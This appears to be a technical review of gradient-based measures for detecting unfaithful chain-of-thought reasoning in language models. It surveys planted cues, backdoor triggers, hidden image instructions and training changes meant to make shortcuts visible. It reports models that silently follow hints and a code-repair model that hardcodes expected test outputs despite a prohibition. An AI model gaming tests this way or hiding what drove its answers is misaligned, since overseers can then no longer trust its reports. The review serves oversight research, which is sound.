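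In the last row, the practitioner does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. The two models' maps differ, but the difference does not suggest a tag, and in practice the practitioner would have no normal model for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation led them to reject the defective models conclusively. Among those who had been warned, people who saw gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image still gave a defective model a median rating of 3. Only people who saw an explanation that tests for a concept chosen in advance rejected it, with a median rating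 of 2.

The failure on untagged images seems less relevant to prompt shares, because a text that someone tests for use of a hint contains the hint, and a share can be computed without anyone recognising it. The false alarms are more worrying, because a conspicuous hint could get a high gradient score even if the model reads it and then calculates the answer anyway. Computing the same score for a model that demonstrably ignores the cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show whether text models behave like image models in this respect.

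*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to their conclusion about unknown shortcuts, arguing that some explanations may be effective after all. It also proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation.

Some later work has nonetheless treated a high score as sufficient to identify a shortcut. *DBR* (2025), a method for making text classifiers rely less on shortcuts, scores tokens with integrated gradients and labels the highest-scoring ones as shortcuts, on the grounds that predictions rely heavily on shortcut words. But a classifier can also rely heavily on a word for good reason, such as "excellent" when it predicts whether a film review is positive.

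### How GPT-2 processes a planted name

The tests so far compared scores with a known cue without examining how the model used it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examined this in GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers trained to classify film reviews. The shortcuts were actors' names that predicted the label.

The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one part of the network passes to another. Each layer of GPT-2 runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. They found that certain heads focused on the actors' names and pushed the model toward a label before it had processed the whole review.

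This led to a different kind of score, Head-based Token Attribution. A head's output at one position is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to, so one can trace its push toward a label back to individual tokens. The researchers compared this score with integrated gradients and LIME, and found it effective at detecting the planted names. They also reduced the model's use of the shortcut by switching off the heads involved. This is stronger evidence than a high score because it shows that removing the suspected mechanism changes the model's behaviour.

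A head that attends to the professor's "42" while the model produces its answer would be a direct path in the same sense. But finding such heads takes more work than one backward pass, and the study doesn't show whether the gradient norm would also have found the names.

### Planted cues in generative models

The closest test to a gradient share comes from Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* They gave language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters several examples of a hidden rule, followed by a new case to solve. All but one of the examples fitted two rules. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters, and only "vvv → vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. They tested whether this decisive example would get the highest score.

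Ye and colleagues scored each example by adding up the scores of its tokens, just as a gradient share adds up the scores of the tokens in a segment. They used the L1 norm and differentiated the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the answer under the other rule. They fine-tuned the models on each task and kept only correct answers.

The gradient norm tended to do better than gradient × input, and integrated gradients came last of the three on all six tasks. Gradient methods generally became less accurate as the models grew. No method worked well on three tasks where the rule depended on things like the tense of a verb or the capitals in a title. In tests on the smallest model, gradient methods held up or improved as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100, even though there were more wrong examples to choose from.

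Some of the gradient norm's apparent errors may not be errors, because the ground truth assumes that the model needs the decisive example. If it does, erasing each example in turn should find the decisive one every time. For the smallest model, erasure placed it among the top two in only 52.5% to 59.0% of cases on four of the tasks, against 93.1% on the letter-adding task. Ye and colleagues found that the model had a default rule. On a task where the answer was either the letter in a fixed position or the odd one out, the model defaulted to the position rule, solving 98.0% of the position cases without the decisive example and 0.5% of the others. When the default rule was correct, the decisive example may have had no influence on the answer. The 50% check in Bastings and colleagues' protocol rules this out.

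By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of several gradient scores for choosing tokens to steer a model's behaviour. It did not plant a cue, so the two findings may differ as much because of the studies' aims as because of their models.

Even a good score can fail if one differentiates the wrong part of the output. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) uses the L2 norm of the gradient to find the parts of an image in which an attacker has hidden instructions for a model. It proves that the norm can miss them when the attacker's intended output starts with a token that the model would probably have produced anyway. The gradient then mostly reflects general expectations about language and shows almost nothing of how the hidden instructions affect the later, harmful tokens. The paper proposes differentiating the length of a hidden state instead of the output's probability.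 Scoring only the first word of "The answer is 42" could cause a similar problem, since the model would begin that way with or without the professor.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the planted cue is a backdoor, a trigger that makes a model behave differently, in one case by answering in French. The researchers scored features (patterns in the model's hidden states) by multiplying each one's gradient by its activation. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French words, even though changing it did not control the backdoor.

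*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) looks for words that trigger refusals in reasoning models without using gradients. It replaces each prompt token in turn with a neutral mask, holds the chain of thought fixed, and measures how much the log-probability of the refusal changes. The words with the largest effects become candidate shortcuts.

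## Do gradient shares track faithful reasoning in language models?

Researchers know which tokens a model used when they plant the cues themselves, but not when a reasoning model follows a hint. Jia and colleagues therefore tested their gradient shares indirectly, by checking whether the shares ranked two models in the same order as outside judges did, and whether the shares improved when a change in training made a model more open about its shortcuts.

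### Three conditions and how to measure them

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The gradient shares cover completeness and necessity but not sufficiency:

| Condition | Meaning | Entropy or KL measure | Gradient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain of thought determines the answer | Entropy of the answer given only the chain of thought (should be low) | none |
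| Completeness | Given the chain of thought, the prompt adds nothing about the answer | KL after masking the prompt (should be low) | Prompt share (should be low) |
| Necessity | The answer depends on the chain of thought | KL after masking the chain of thought (should be high) | Reasoning share (should be high) |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Suppose a model sees only the reasoning, without the question or the professor's guess. If the reasoning is "84 × 3 = 252, 252 ÷ 7 = 36", the model puts nearly all the probability on 36 and the entropy is close to zero. If the reasoning contains only general remarks about multiplication, and the model gives a hundred numbers equal probability, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6.

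The KL measures compare two sets of answer probabilities. One set, p, comes from the full text. The other, q, comes from the same text with a mask that stops attention from reaching one part of it. Summing over the possible answers a,

KL = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

This measure is zero if the mask has no effect. Masking is a large change, so unlike a gradient, the measure does not depend on the effect of a tiny change. But masking also produces text unlike anything in the model's training data.

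### Two models on hinted science questions

For their validation, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They used judge models to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint for 89.4% of the changed answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did for 54.3%. The gradient shares ranked the two models in the same order, with a lower prompt share and a higher reasoning share for Qwen3-8B. The KL measure of necessity ranked them in the opposite order.

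This is weak evidence for the shares, mainly because there are only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would order two models correctly half the time. The two shares also don't confirm the result independently. If the answer is a single letter, they add up to 1, so the model with the lower prompt share must have the higher reasoning share. The models also differ in size, training and probably how much they write, and a longer chain of thought tends to raise the reasoning share by itself.

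Agreement across many models would still not show that the shares can identify which individual answers have unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the prompt share were 0.1 for every Qwen answer and 0.2 for every DeepSeek answer, whether or not the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The averages would order the models correctly, but the share would not help an overseer, who has to decide which of DeepSeek's answers to distrust. Jia and colleagues give no detection accuracy for individual answers.

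Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on other measures, using FaithCoT-Bench, which has 1,304 chains of thought that people labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher unfaithfulness score to a randomly chosen unfaithful example than to a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

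One of the measures removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. As with the reasoning share, strong dependence on the reasoning counts as a sign of faithfulness. On 633 examples from two open models, its AUROC was 0.349, clearly worse than guessing. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for reasoning that the annotators considered post hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is removed, while a rationalisation built tightly around one answer no longer supports it.

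They also found that a wrong answer predicted unfaithfulness better (0.696) than any of their algorithmic measures, because 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, none of those measures was detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to judge the reasoning, reached 0.782 overall and 0.679 on wrong answers. They did not test gradient shares, which may do better. But step removal also had a sensible rationale, and its results were the opposite of what that rationale predicted.

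### Why near-certain answers disturb the KL measures

Jia and colleagues prefer the gradient shares because KL becomes erratic when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Suppose masking the prompt leaves 42 with a probability of 0.01 and 36 with 0.99. With these same masked probabilities, KL is 2.1 if the model gave 42 a probability of 0.6 with the full text, and 4.6 if it gave 0.999.

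When the model is nearly certain of its answer, KL is close to −log q(42), so it depends on exactly how unlikely the mask makes that answer. If the mask lowered the probability of 42 to 0.0001 instead of 0.01, KL would be 9.2 instead of 4.6, although the masked model would hardly ever answer 42 in either case.

Jia and colleagues show the effect in a model trained on code repair. The KL measure of the direct path varied strongly with the entropy of the answer, but in no consistent direction. The prompt share varied more smoothly, which suggests it is more stable, but a score that barely responded to anything would also vary smoothly. The cancellation that keeps the model's confidence from affecting the share also holds only for one-token answers, and here the answer was a program.

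The KL measure of necessity can also be low when a model did use its reasoning, because masking the reasoning changes little if the model can reach the same answer from the prompt alone. Jia and colleagues make this point about the version that uses a separate reference model. This might also explain the reversal on GPQA. The hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is masked, so a model that had openly reasoned its way to the hinted answer could give that answer again.

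### Four changes to training

The rest of the evidence comes from models that Jia and colleagues trained. Their baseline is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt (four or eight in these experiments), and each response receives a reward. The update then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If three of four responses copy a correct guess and the fourth miscalculates, copying becomes more likely, whatever reasoning accompanies it.

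Jia and colleagues leave the writing and the rewards alone and change only the update:

- **Update Mask:** while the software computes the update, the answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt.
- **Gradient Mask:** attention works as usual, but no gradient flows back through the answer's attention to the prompt.
- **CoT Gradient:** a weight acts at every position in the text, and its gradient adds up contributions from all of them. This method keeps only the contributions from reasoning tokens.
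- **FACT:** the software shifts the numbers in the prompt's embeddings by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss, and then updates the model on the shifted prompt.

Neither mask fully closes the direct path, because the hidden states of the reasoning tokens can still carry the professor's guess to the answer.

### Hinted arithmetic

With ordinary training, the arithmetic model, Gemma 3 1B, followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom wrote the hint's value in its reasoning. Singhal and Kumar reported a similar result on multiple-choice questions in *Believe it or Not*. They used GRPO to train a Gemma 3 model of the same size to exploit hints silently. It never mentioned the hints, and it reached 98% accuracy with them and 38% without. Silent hint use therefore doesn't seem limited to Jia and colleagues' set-up.

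All four modified methods raised the mention rate substantially. Most still levelled off near 75% accuracy, about what a model gets by copying every hint, but CoT Gradient answered clearly more questions correctly when the hint was wrong. The gradient shares broadly matched these results, with a lower prompt share and a higher reasoning share than after ordinary training, most clearly for CoT Gradient.

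However, the mention rate is a poor measure of honesty because it counts every chain of thought that contains the hint's value, and in three quarters of the questions that value is also the right answer. A model that ignored the hint and wrote out every sum correctly would score at least 75%. So a rise could mean that the model states that it copied the hint, or that it has started writing out its arithmetic.

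To see whether the mentions had any influence, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, and measured how far the answer's probabilities moved:

index = (KL from changing the reasoning − KL from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two)

If changing 42 to 84 in the reasoning gives a KL of 3 and the same change in the prompt gives 1, the index is 0.5. The index fell further and further below zero with ordinary training, but stayed near zero or above with CoT Gradient, Gradient Mask and Update Mask. FACT also scored higher than ordinary training, but less consistently.

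This is the best evidence from the arithmetic experiment because it comes from changing the text itself and doesn't rely on gradients. It shows that the number in the reasoning had come to affect the answer. But an index near zero means that the two changes affect the answer equally, so in those cases much of the influence still came directly from the prompt. The index may also partly duplicate the mention rate, because there is nothing to change when the reasoning doesn't contain the value. And if an answer follows an altered 36 at the end of a correct calculation, that suggests the reasoning mediates the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning discloses a shortcut.

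### Code repair

The code-repair model was Gemma 3 4B. Under all five kinds of training, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests by hardcoding a table of the expected outputs, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The prompt in the example Jia and colleagues print forbids hardcoding.

After ordinary training, the model almost never wrote the table in its reasoning, and Gradient Mask did no better. CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT all made the table appear much more often, and CoT Gradient did so most reliably. A language model that judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut gave consistent results, finding that it almost always did with CoT Gradient.

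The prompt share split the methods the same way, since it was lower for these three than for ordinary training and Gradient Mask, the two that hid the table. A random ranking of the five methods would put those two highest one time in ten, so this is a somewhat harder test than ordering two models. Jia and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model. The shares didn't match finer differences in disclosure, since Update Mask and FACT had the highest reasoning shares but CoT Gradient disclosed the table most reliably.

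One likely reason Gradient Mask failed is that the answer tokens still receive the test cases from the prompt through attention while the software computes the answer's probability. The update can then train later processing at those positions to make better use of the test cases. Update Mask keeps the test cases from reaching the answer tokens through that attention, so the update favours a table that the reasoning already contains.

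In the printed example, the "disclosure" is a table that appears in the reasoning but is presented as a repair. The model first writes routine remarks, for instance that the program reads the dimensions incorrectly or fails on empty input. It then introduces a corrected version and writes the table. In effect, it drafts its final program in the reasoning and then copies it.

Copying a draft from the reasoning would improve all of the measures almost automatically, because the reasoning would determine the answer and the answer's tokens would depend on matching tokens in the reasoning. The draft also makes the reasoning longer. So the experiment shows that the shares respond to a change in how the model produces its answer, but the change is to copying, which is the easiest to detect. An overseer who can read the final program would find the table there anyway. The shares would be useful in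 practice for tasks where the output doesn't reveal the shortcut.

### Mathematics without hints in training

Both experiments so far tested models on the task on which they had learned the shortcut. Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient because the two masks were too computationally demanding. The masks need attention between every pair of tokens in explicit form, and the responses could run to 10,000 tokens.

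CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on problems without hints. It also did not make the model resist wrong hints, which both versions followed about equally often. But when the ordinary model followed a hint, it mentioned the hint less and less as training went on. With CoT Gradient, explicit mentions held steady and implicit mentions levelled off at about 90%. The prompt share fell and the reasoning share rose over training. The difference remained when Jia and colleagues looked only at responses that followed the hint, so it does not come from problems where the model ignored the hint.

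This is the most persuasive of the three experiments. The training did not reward the model for mentioning hints, and because every hint was wrong, a correct calculation would not normally produce the hint's value. But the explicit mentions are more informative than the 90% figure. In the arithmetic experiment, an implicit mention meant only that the reasoning contained the hint's value. Here every response in question gave that value as its answer, so any reasoning that ended by stating its answer would count as an implicit mention, even if it worked backwards from 42 to 294 without mentioning the professor.

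### When the training acts on the measure

Some of these methods come close to training the very quantity that later serves to evaluate them. FACT is the clearest case. It shifts each number in the prompt's embeddings by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Putting that shift into the approximation for small changes gives

loss(e + δ) ≈ loss(e) + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries)

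Training can make a rewarded answer likely on the shifted prompt by reducing the ordinary loss or by shrinking the gradient at the prompt. The prompt share measures the length of the same kind of gradient, using the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm, so a lower share after FACT partly reflects the training objective itself. The model could become insensitive to a shift of 0.05 and still respond fully when 42 changes to 57. In line with this concern, FACT performed least consistently in the arithmetic test that actually changed the hint.

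Update Mask has the same relationship with the KL measure of the direct path, because it trains the model under nearly the condition the measure later imposes. Update Mask also trains for something close to sufficiency.

The overlap does not explain all the results. Gradient Mask interferes with gradients between the answer and the prompt more directly than any other method, yet it failed to lower the prompt share in code repair. CoT Gradient changes which positions train the weights and does not penalise sensitivity to the prompt. In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues also measured how much the prompt improved a separate reference model's predictions once that model had the reasoning. This measure also generally separated the modified methods from ordinary training, and it cannot pick up peculiarities of the trained model's gradients.

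Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests of what happens inside a model. They say that gradients estimate only local sensitivity, and that the entropy and KL measures depend on the choice of model and mask. They also stress that their methods mainly reveal shortcuts, often without removing them, and that larger models, longer tasks and subtler shortcuts remain untested.

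### Verbalisation as a yardstick

In almost every comparison above, the shares count as right when they agree with verbalisation. But the shares measure which parts of the text the answer is sensitive to, not what the reasoning discloses. When a model works back from 42 to 294 and then answers from its own false calculation, a high reasoning share would be correct even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. Validating against verbalisation would count that share as an error.

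Zaman and Srivastava make a related complaint about hint tests. They argue that any short account of a large computation must leave things out, so a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* also questions the assumption that a chain of thought should mention everything that influenced the answer. For oversight, that assumption still seems reasonable when the influence is a leaked answer key, but it is harder to defend for every phrase that slightly changes the probability of an answer.

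Even if acknowledging a hint is accepted as the measure of faithfulness, it is hard to score, and Young's classifiers disagreed. One classifier looked for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. It counted 82.6% of the answers that the hint had changed as acknowledging the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 69.7%.

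For the professor hint, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always named the professor, but Sonnet 4 often did not classify it as relying on his opinion. A phrase search would count a sentence such as "The professor says 42, but let me check", followed by a dubious check that arrives at 42, but a careful judge might not. A companion study by Young found agreement between classifiers on these hints as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The arithmetic experiment searched only for the number 42, which is a looser test than either classifier.

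The choice of classifier can also change which model looks more honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the phrase search and seventh under Sonnet 4. The largest gap that the switch reversed was between Qwen3.5-27B and AI2's 32-billion-parameter OLMo, which scored 98.9% and 71.9% under the phrase search but 68.3% and 81.0% under Sonnet 4. Jia and colleagues' two models were 35 points apart, more than any gap that reversed in Young's data, so their order on GPQA is probably correct. A validation on models with closer scores would have to show that their order stays the same under a different classifier.

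Verbalisation rates also vary with the set-up and the type of hint. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. By Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5% of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. A gradient share that tracks verbalisation closely for one type of hint might therefore not do so for another.

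Finally, a system can get a perfect verbalisation score even if its model credits hints no more often than before. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a program that wraps around a model. The score is the fraction of hint-influenced answers whose explanation credits the hint. When an explanation doesn't credit the hint, the program removes the hint and reruns the model. The new answer is the one the model gives without a hint, so the case no longer counts as influenced, and only the credited cases remain. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that a second model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. Such a program might well benefit users by blocking hidden influence, but it doesn't change the model, so the model's gradient shares on the original hinted prompts would stay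 the same.

### Work since May 2026

Later papers that cite these experiments have not repeated them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists the work among attempts to strengthen the causal role of reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, group it with methods that assess a chain of thought as a whole, whereas they examine the steps within it. They use a strong language model to judge which steps logically support which later ones, then measure how much each step, and the answer, depends on earlier steps that were not judged to support it.

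Liu and colleagues' measure fills a gap left by the reasoning share, which adds all the steps together. It doesn't replace the prompt share, though, because every term in the measure takes the question as given. If the question contains a hint and the model copies it straight into the answer, the measure doesn't detect the copying.

One of their results also bears on the problem with near-certain answers. Answers that depended more on unsupported steps were consistently more uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but they were not consistently more often wrong. Some of the correlation with uncertainty may come from the measure itself, which compares probabilities and so finds almost no difference when a model is certain of its answer both with and without those steps. Any test of the gradient shares should therefore check that they don't just track the model's confidence.

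Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also use derivatives in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, but they track the derivatives from layer to layer for each token of the reasoning and train a classifier on the resulting features. Their method can assess individual chains of thought and locate where the reasoning goes wrong, but it needs labelled examples.

No similar test exists for the two gradient shares, although one would be easy to run. FaithCoT-Bench already has human labels for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, whose weights are public, so computing the shares would take one backward pass per response. Reporting the results separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the shares detect unfaithful reasoning or mostly detect mistakes, as did several of the measures that Angdembay and colleagues tried.

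## Why do reasoning tokens take most of the attribution?

Comparisons of gradient shares across chains of thought have to account for length. Jia and colleagues sum the token scores, and even a token that hardly matters usually scores slightly above zero. A long chain of thought can therefore take most of the total through many tokens that each have almost no effect.

Suppose the professor's guess scores 1.0 and the prompt's 100 other tokens score 0.01 each, for a total of 2.0. If the reasoning has 200 tokens that also score 0.01 each, its total is also 2.0, and the prompt's share is 50% (leaving aside the answer's own tokens). If the model instead writes 1,800 reasoning tokens with the same score each, their total is 18.0 and the prompt's share drops to 10%. The guess still scores 1.0, so the answer is as sensitive to it as before, but the lower share makes it look as if the model relied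 mostly on its reasoning.

The example assumes that unimportant tokens keep the same score however many there are. Real scores might fall as the text gets longer, because attention spreads over more tokens. If they fell in inverse proportion to the length, the reasoning's total would not grow at all. The strength of the effect in practice would have to be measured. The effect matters whenever two models write different amounts, as the two that Jia and colleagues compared on GPQA may have done.

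### Correcting for length

The obvious remedy is to combine the scores differently. This table gives the prompt's part of the total in the example above, and in a version with a longer prompt:

| Way of combining the scores | 100 other prompt tokens, 200 reasoning tokens | 100 other prompt tokens, 1,800 reasoning tokens | 1,000 other prompt tokens, 200 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50% | 10% | 85% |
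| Sum divided by the square root of the number of tokens | 58% | 32% | 71% |
| Mean per token | 66% | 66% | 52% |
| Highest single score | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The mean doesn't change when the model adds more reasoning of the same kind, but irrelevant words in the prompt still dilute it, as the last column shows. The square root, which Wang and colleagues use, reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it.

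*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses the highest score to find the earlier turns of a conversation behind a model's statement. It scores whole sentences first, to reduce noise from spikes on punctuation and common words, and then gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence. This handles length well in the example, but it misses influence spread across many tokens. A calculation that depended on 20 numbers with a score of 0.3 each would rank below a single guess with a score of 1.0. A longer text also has more chances to contain one abnormally high score.

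Another option is to keep the sums and compare only answers with reasoning of similar length. Length alone then can't explain a difference in the prompt share. But length may depend on how the model found its answer. If copying usually takes 100 tokens of reasoning and calculating takes 300, a comparison at 200 tokens leaves out most of the data and compares unusually long copying with unusually short calculation.

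Comparing the guess with a control span leaves the reasoning tokens out of the calculation. A researcher could add a sentence such as "The professor's office is room 57" to the prompt and compare the score at 57 with the score at the guess. If the guess scores 1.0 and the room number 0.01, the ratio is 100 to 1 however much the model writes. The control also shows whether numbers get high scores just because they are numbers, which would guard against false alarms like those in Adebayo and colleagues' image classifiers. But the researcher has to know which part of the prompt to suspect, which isn't necessary when using shares. The control could also fail if the model treated 57 as a possible answer.

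Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, faced a similar problem with models that take both images and text. Existing methods gave option letters and punctuation higher scores than the relevant parts of the image. To correct this, they mask the image, the text and then both, and measure how far the log-probability of the model's response drops each time. Applied to prompt and reasoning, their formula would be

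prompt's part = ½ (drop without the prompt + drop without both − drop without the reasoning)

with the reasoning's part defined the same way. If the three drops are 1 without the prompt, 3 without the reasoning and 6 without both, the prompt gets 2 and the reasoning gets 4. One would then rescale the token scores so that the prompt's scores add up to a third of the total. Reasoning tokens that do nothing should hardly change these amounts. However, the share would then come entirely from masking, with all the problems of unnatural text that this brings, and the gradients would only show how to divide each part among its tokens.

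### When the reasoning replaces the prompt

As well as length, a low prompt share reflects the fact that the answer depends less directly on the prompt once the model has written out some of its reasoning. After writing "252 ÷ 7", for example, a model can finish the calculation without going back to the question.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan and colleagues compared attribution for answers given with and without reasoning, using Qwen3-8B on a task from RULER, a set of artificial problems with long texts. The text scatters variable assignments such as X1 = V and X2 = X1 among irrelevant material, and the model has to follow the chain of assignments. It answered correctly both directly and with a chain of thought. The input received 19% of the attribution for the direct answer and 7% for the answer with reasoning, and the paper reports that the reasoning's share grows with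 its length. A caption assigns the other 81% for the direct answer to reasoning tokens, which is puzzling because a direct answer should have almost none.

Recovery, the fraction of the key input tokens that rank in the top 10% of all input tokens, fell from 26% to 9% with reasoning. The ranking leaves out everything the model wrote, so the fall can't come from the reasoning just taking a larger share of the total attribution. If every input score had shrunk tenfold, their order would have stayed the same. A random ranking would recover about 10%, so with reasoning the scores no longer showed which parts of the input mattered.

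This striking result comes from a single example. The paper's main text also lists AttnLRP as the source of the recovery figures, while an appendix lists a method that masks parts of the input. In larger tests, with 100 correctly answered problems for each version of the variable task, AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23% of the key tokens and masking recovered 1% to 6%. These tests did not include direct answers for comparison.

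AttnLRP also differs from a gradient norm. It starts with the output's score and passes it backward through the network, using rules that keep the total constant at each layer, so any attribution the reasoning tokens gain must come from other tokens. The gradient norm at the professor's guess isn't constrained this way. It could stay the same as the reasoning grows, although dividing by the total would then lower the guess's share. The experiment therefore makes it likely that gradient shares behave similarly, but it didn't measure them.

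Pan and colleagues regard the concentration of attribution on reasoning tokens as a fault. Someone who wants to explain a mathematical proof usually wants to know the assumptions behind it, and an attribution that points to the second-to-last line is little help. But in a test for shortcuts, an answer that relies on its reasoning should have a low prompt share, although that share doesn't show where the reasoning came from.

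### Attributing the reasoning in turn

Recursive attribution fills this gap by treating the reasoning as something else to explain. Suppose the model writes "A Stanford professor is probably right, so 42" and answers 42. FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues' method, would proceed like this:

1. Attribute the answer to all the earlier text, and scale the scores so that they add up to 1.
2. Build a new target from the reasoning tokens. Each one counts in proportion to the score it has just received, so the "42" in the reasoning counts for much more than "probably".
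3. Attribute this new target to the earlier text in the same way.
4. Multiply the new prompt scores by the fraction of the attribution that first went to the reasoning, and add them to the prompt scores from step 1.

Each round of attribution is called a hop. With invented numbers, the result could be:

| | Guess in the prompt | Rest of the prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 0, which explains the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
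| Hop 1, which explains the reasoning | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 |

The 0.36 in the last column is still unexplained, and further hops can divide it up. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the prompt's scores in successive hops, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ the fractions that went to the reasoning, then

final prompt scores = w₀ + ρ₀ · w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁ · w₂ + …

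Attribution to the guess rose from 0.05 to 0.50 because the method traced the 42 in the reasoning back to the prompt. If the model had calculated 36 instead, hop 1 should lead mostly to 84, 3 and 7. Either way, the answer may just copy the last number in the reasoning, so hop 0 would look much the same and only hop 1 could distinguish the two cases.

It helps to look at each hop's score as well as the total. In the table, 0.05 of the guess's score is direct and 0.45 came through the reasoning. A model that wrote general remarks and silently copied the guess should show the opposite pattern, with most of the guess's score in hop 0. The two cases could have the same total, but an overseer could catch only the first by reading the reasoning.

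Computing a separate attribution for each reasoning token is slow. FlashTrace avoids this repetition because a source token's contribution to any later position is a vector that depends only on the source, multiplied by an attention weight. If three target tokens attend to the source with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the vector once, by 0.6.

It then asks how much smaller the target would be without this contribution. For a target vector y and a contribution z,

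score = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If z is (−1, 0), removing it would make the target larger, so the score is zero. FlashTrace therefore ignores contributions that oppose the target, and it uses no gradients at all.

### How much recursion helps

For 5,000 tokens of generated text, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. On variable tracking, it recovered between 51% and 76% of the key tokens, and no other method recovered more than 26%. On tasks that only required finding facts in a long text, it was often about as accurate as the best alternative. For example, when there were two facts to find, it recovered 48% and the best alternative recovered 47%. When there were eight, both it and AttnLRP recovered about 8%.

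It is less clear whether recursion accounts for these gains. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops only on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions. They removed input tokens in order of their attribution scores and measured the probability of the model's original output, so lower values are better. RISE averages this probability over the removal steps, and MAS adds a penalty when the size of the scores doesn't match the size of the drop in probability.

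| Hops after the first attribution | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The paper describes the first hop as a significant improvement, but MAS improved by only 0.004 and RISE got slightly worse. Even without recursion, FlashTrace did better than the best alternative, which scored 0.146 and 0.228. Recursion moved attribution from the reasoning to the input, which held most of it after three hops, but this apparently changed the order of the input tokens very little. The large advantage on variable tracking could still come from recursion, but there is no version without recursion to compare.

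The tests are also limited as evidence about shortcuts because they include only correct answers and measure the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. A word in the prompt can therefore count as important because it shaped the reasoning, even if the answer didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

Pan and colleagues also ran a version that attributes every reasoning token separately. It took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72 and scored 0.116 on RISE and 0.193 on MAS, so combining the tokens loses some accuracy.

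### Tracing by sentence and by turn

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that works with sentences instead of tokens and can start from any existing attribution score. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE scores all the earlier sentences, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. These scores are the weights in a graph that links each generated sentence to the text before it.

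Suppose the answer draws 0.1 on the question, 0.1 on the hint and 0.8 on a sentence of reasoning, and that sentence draws 0.2 on the question and 0.8 on the hint. Adding up the routes gives

hint = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

question = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

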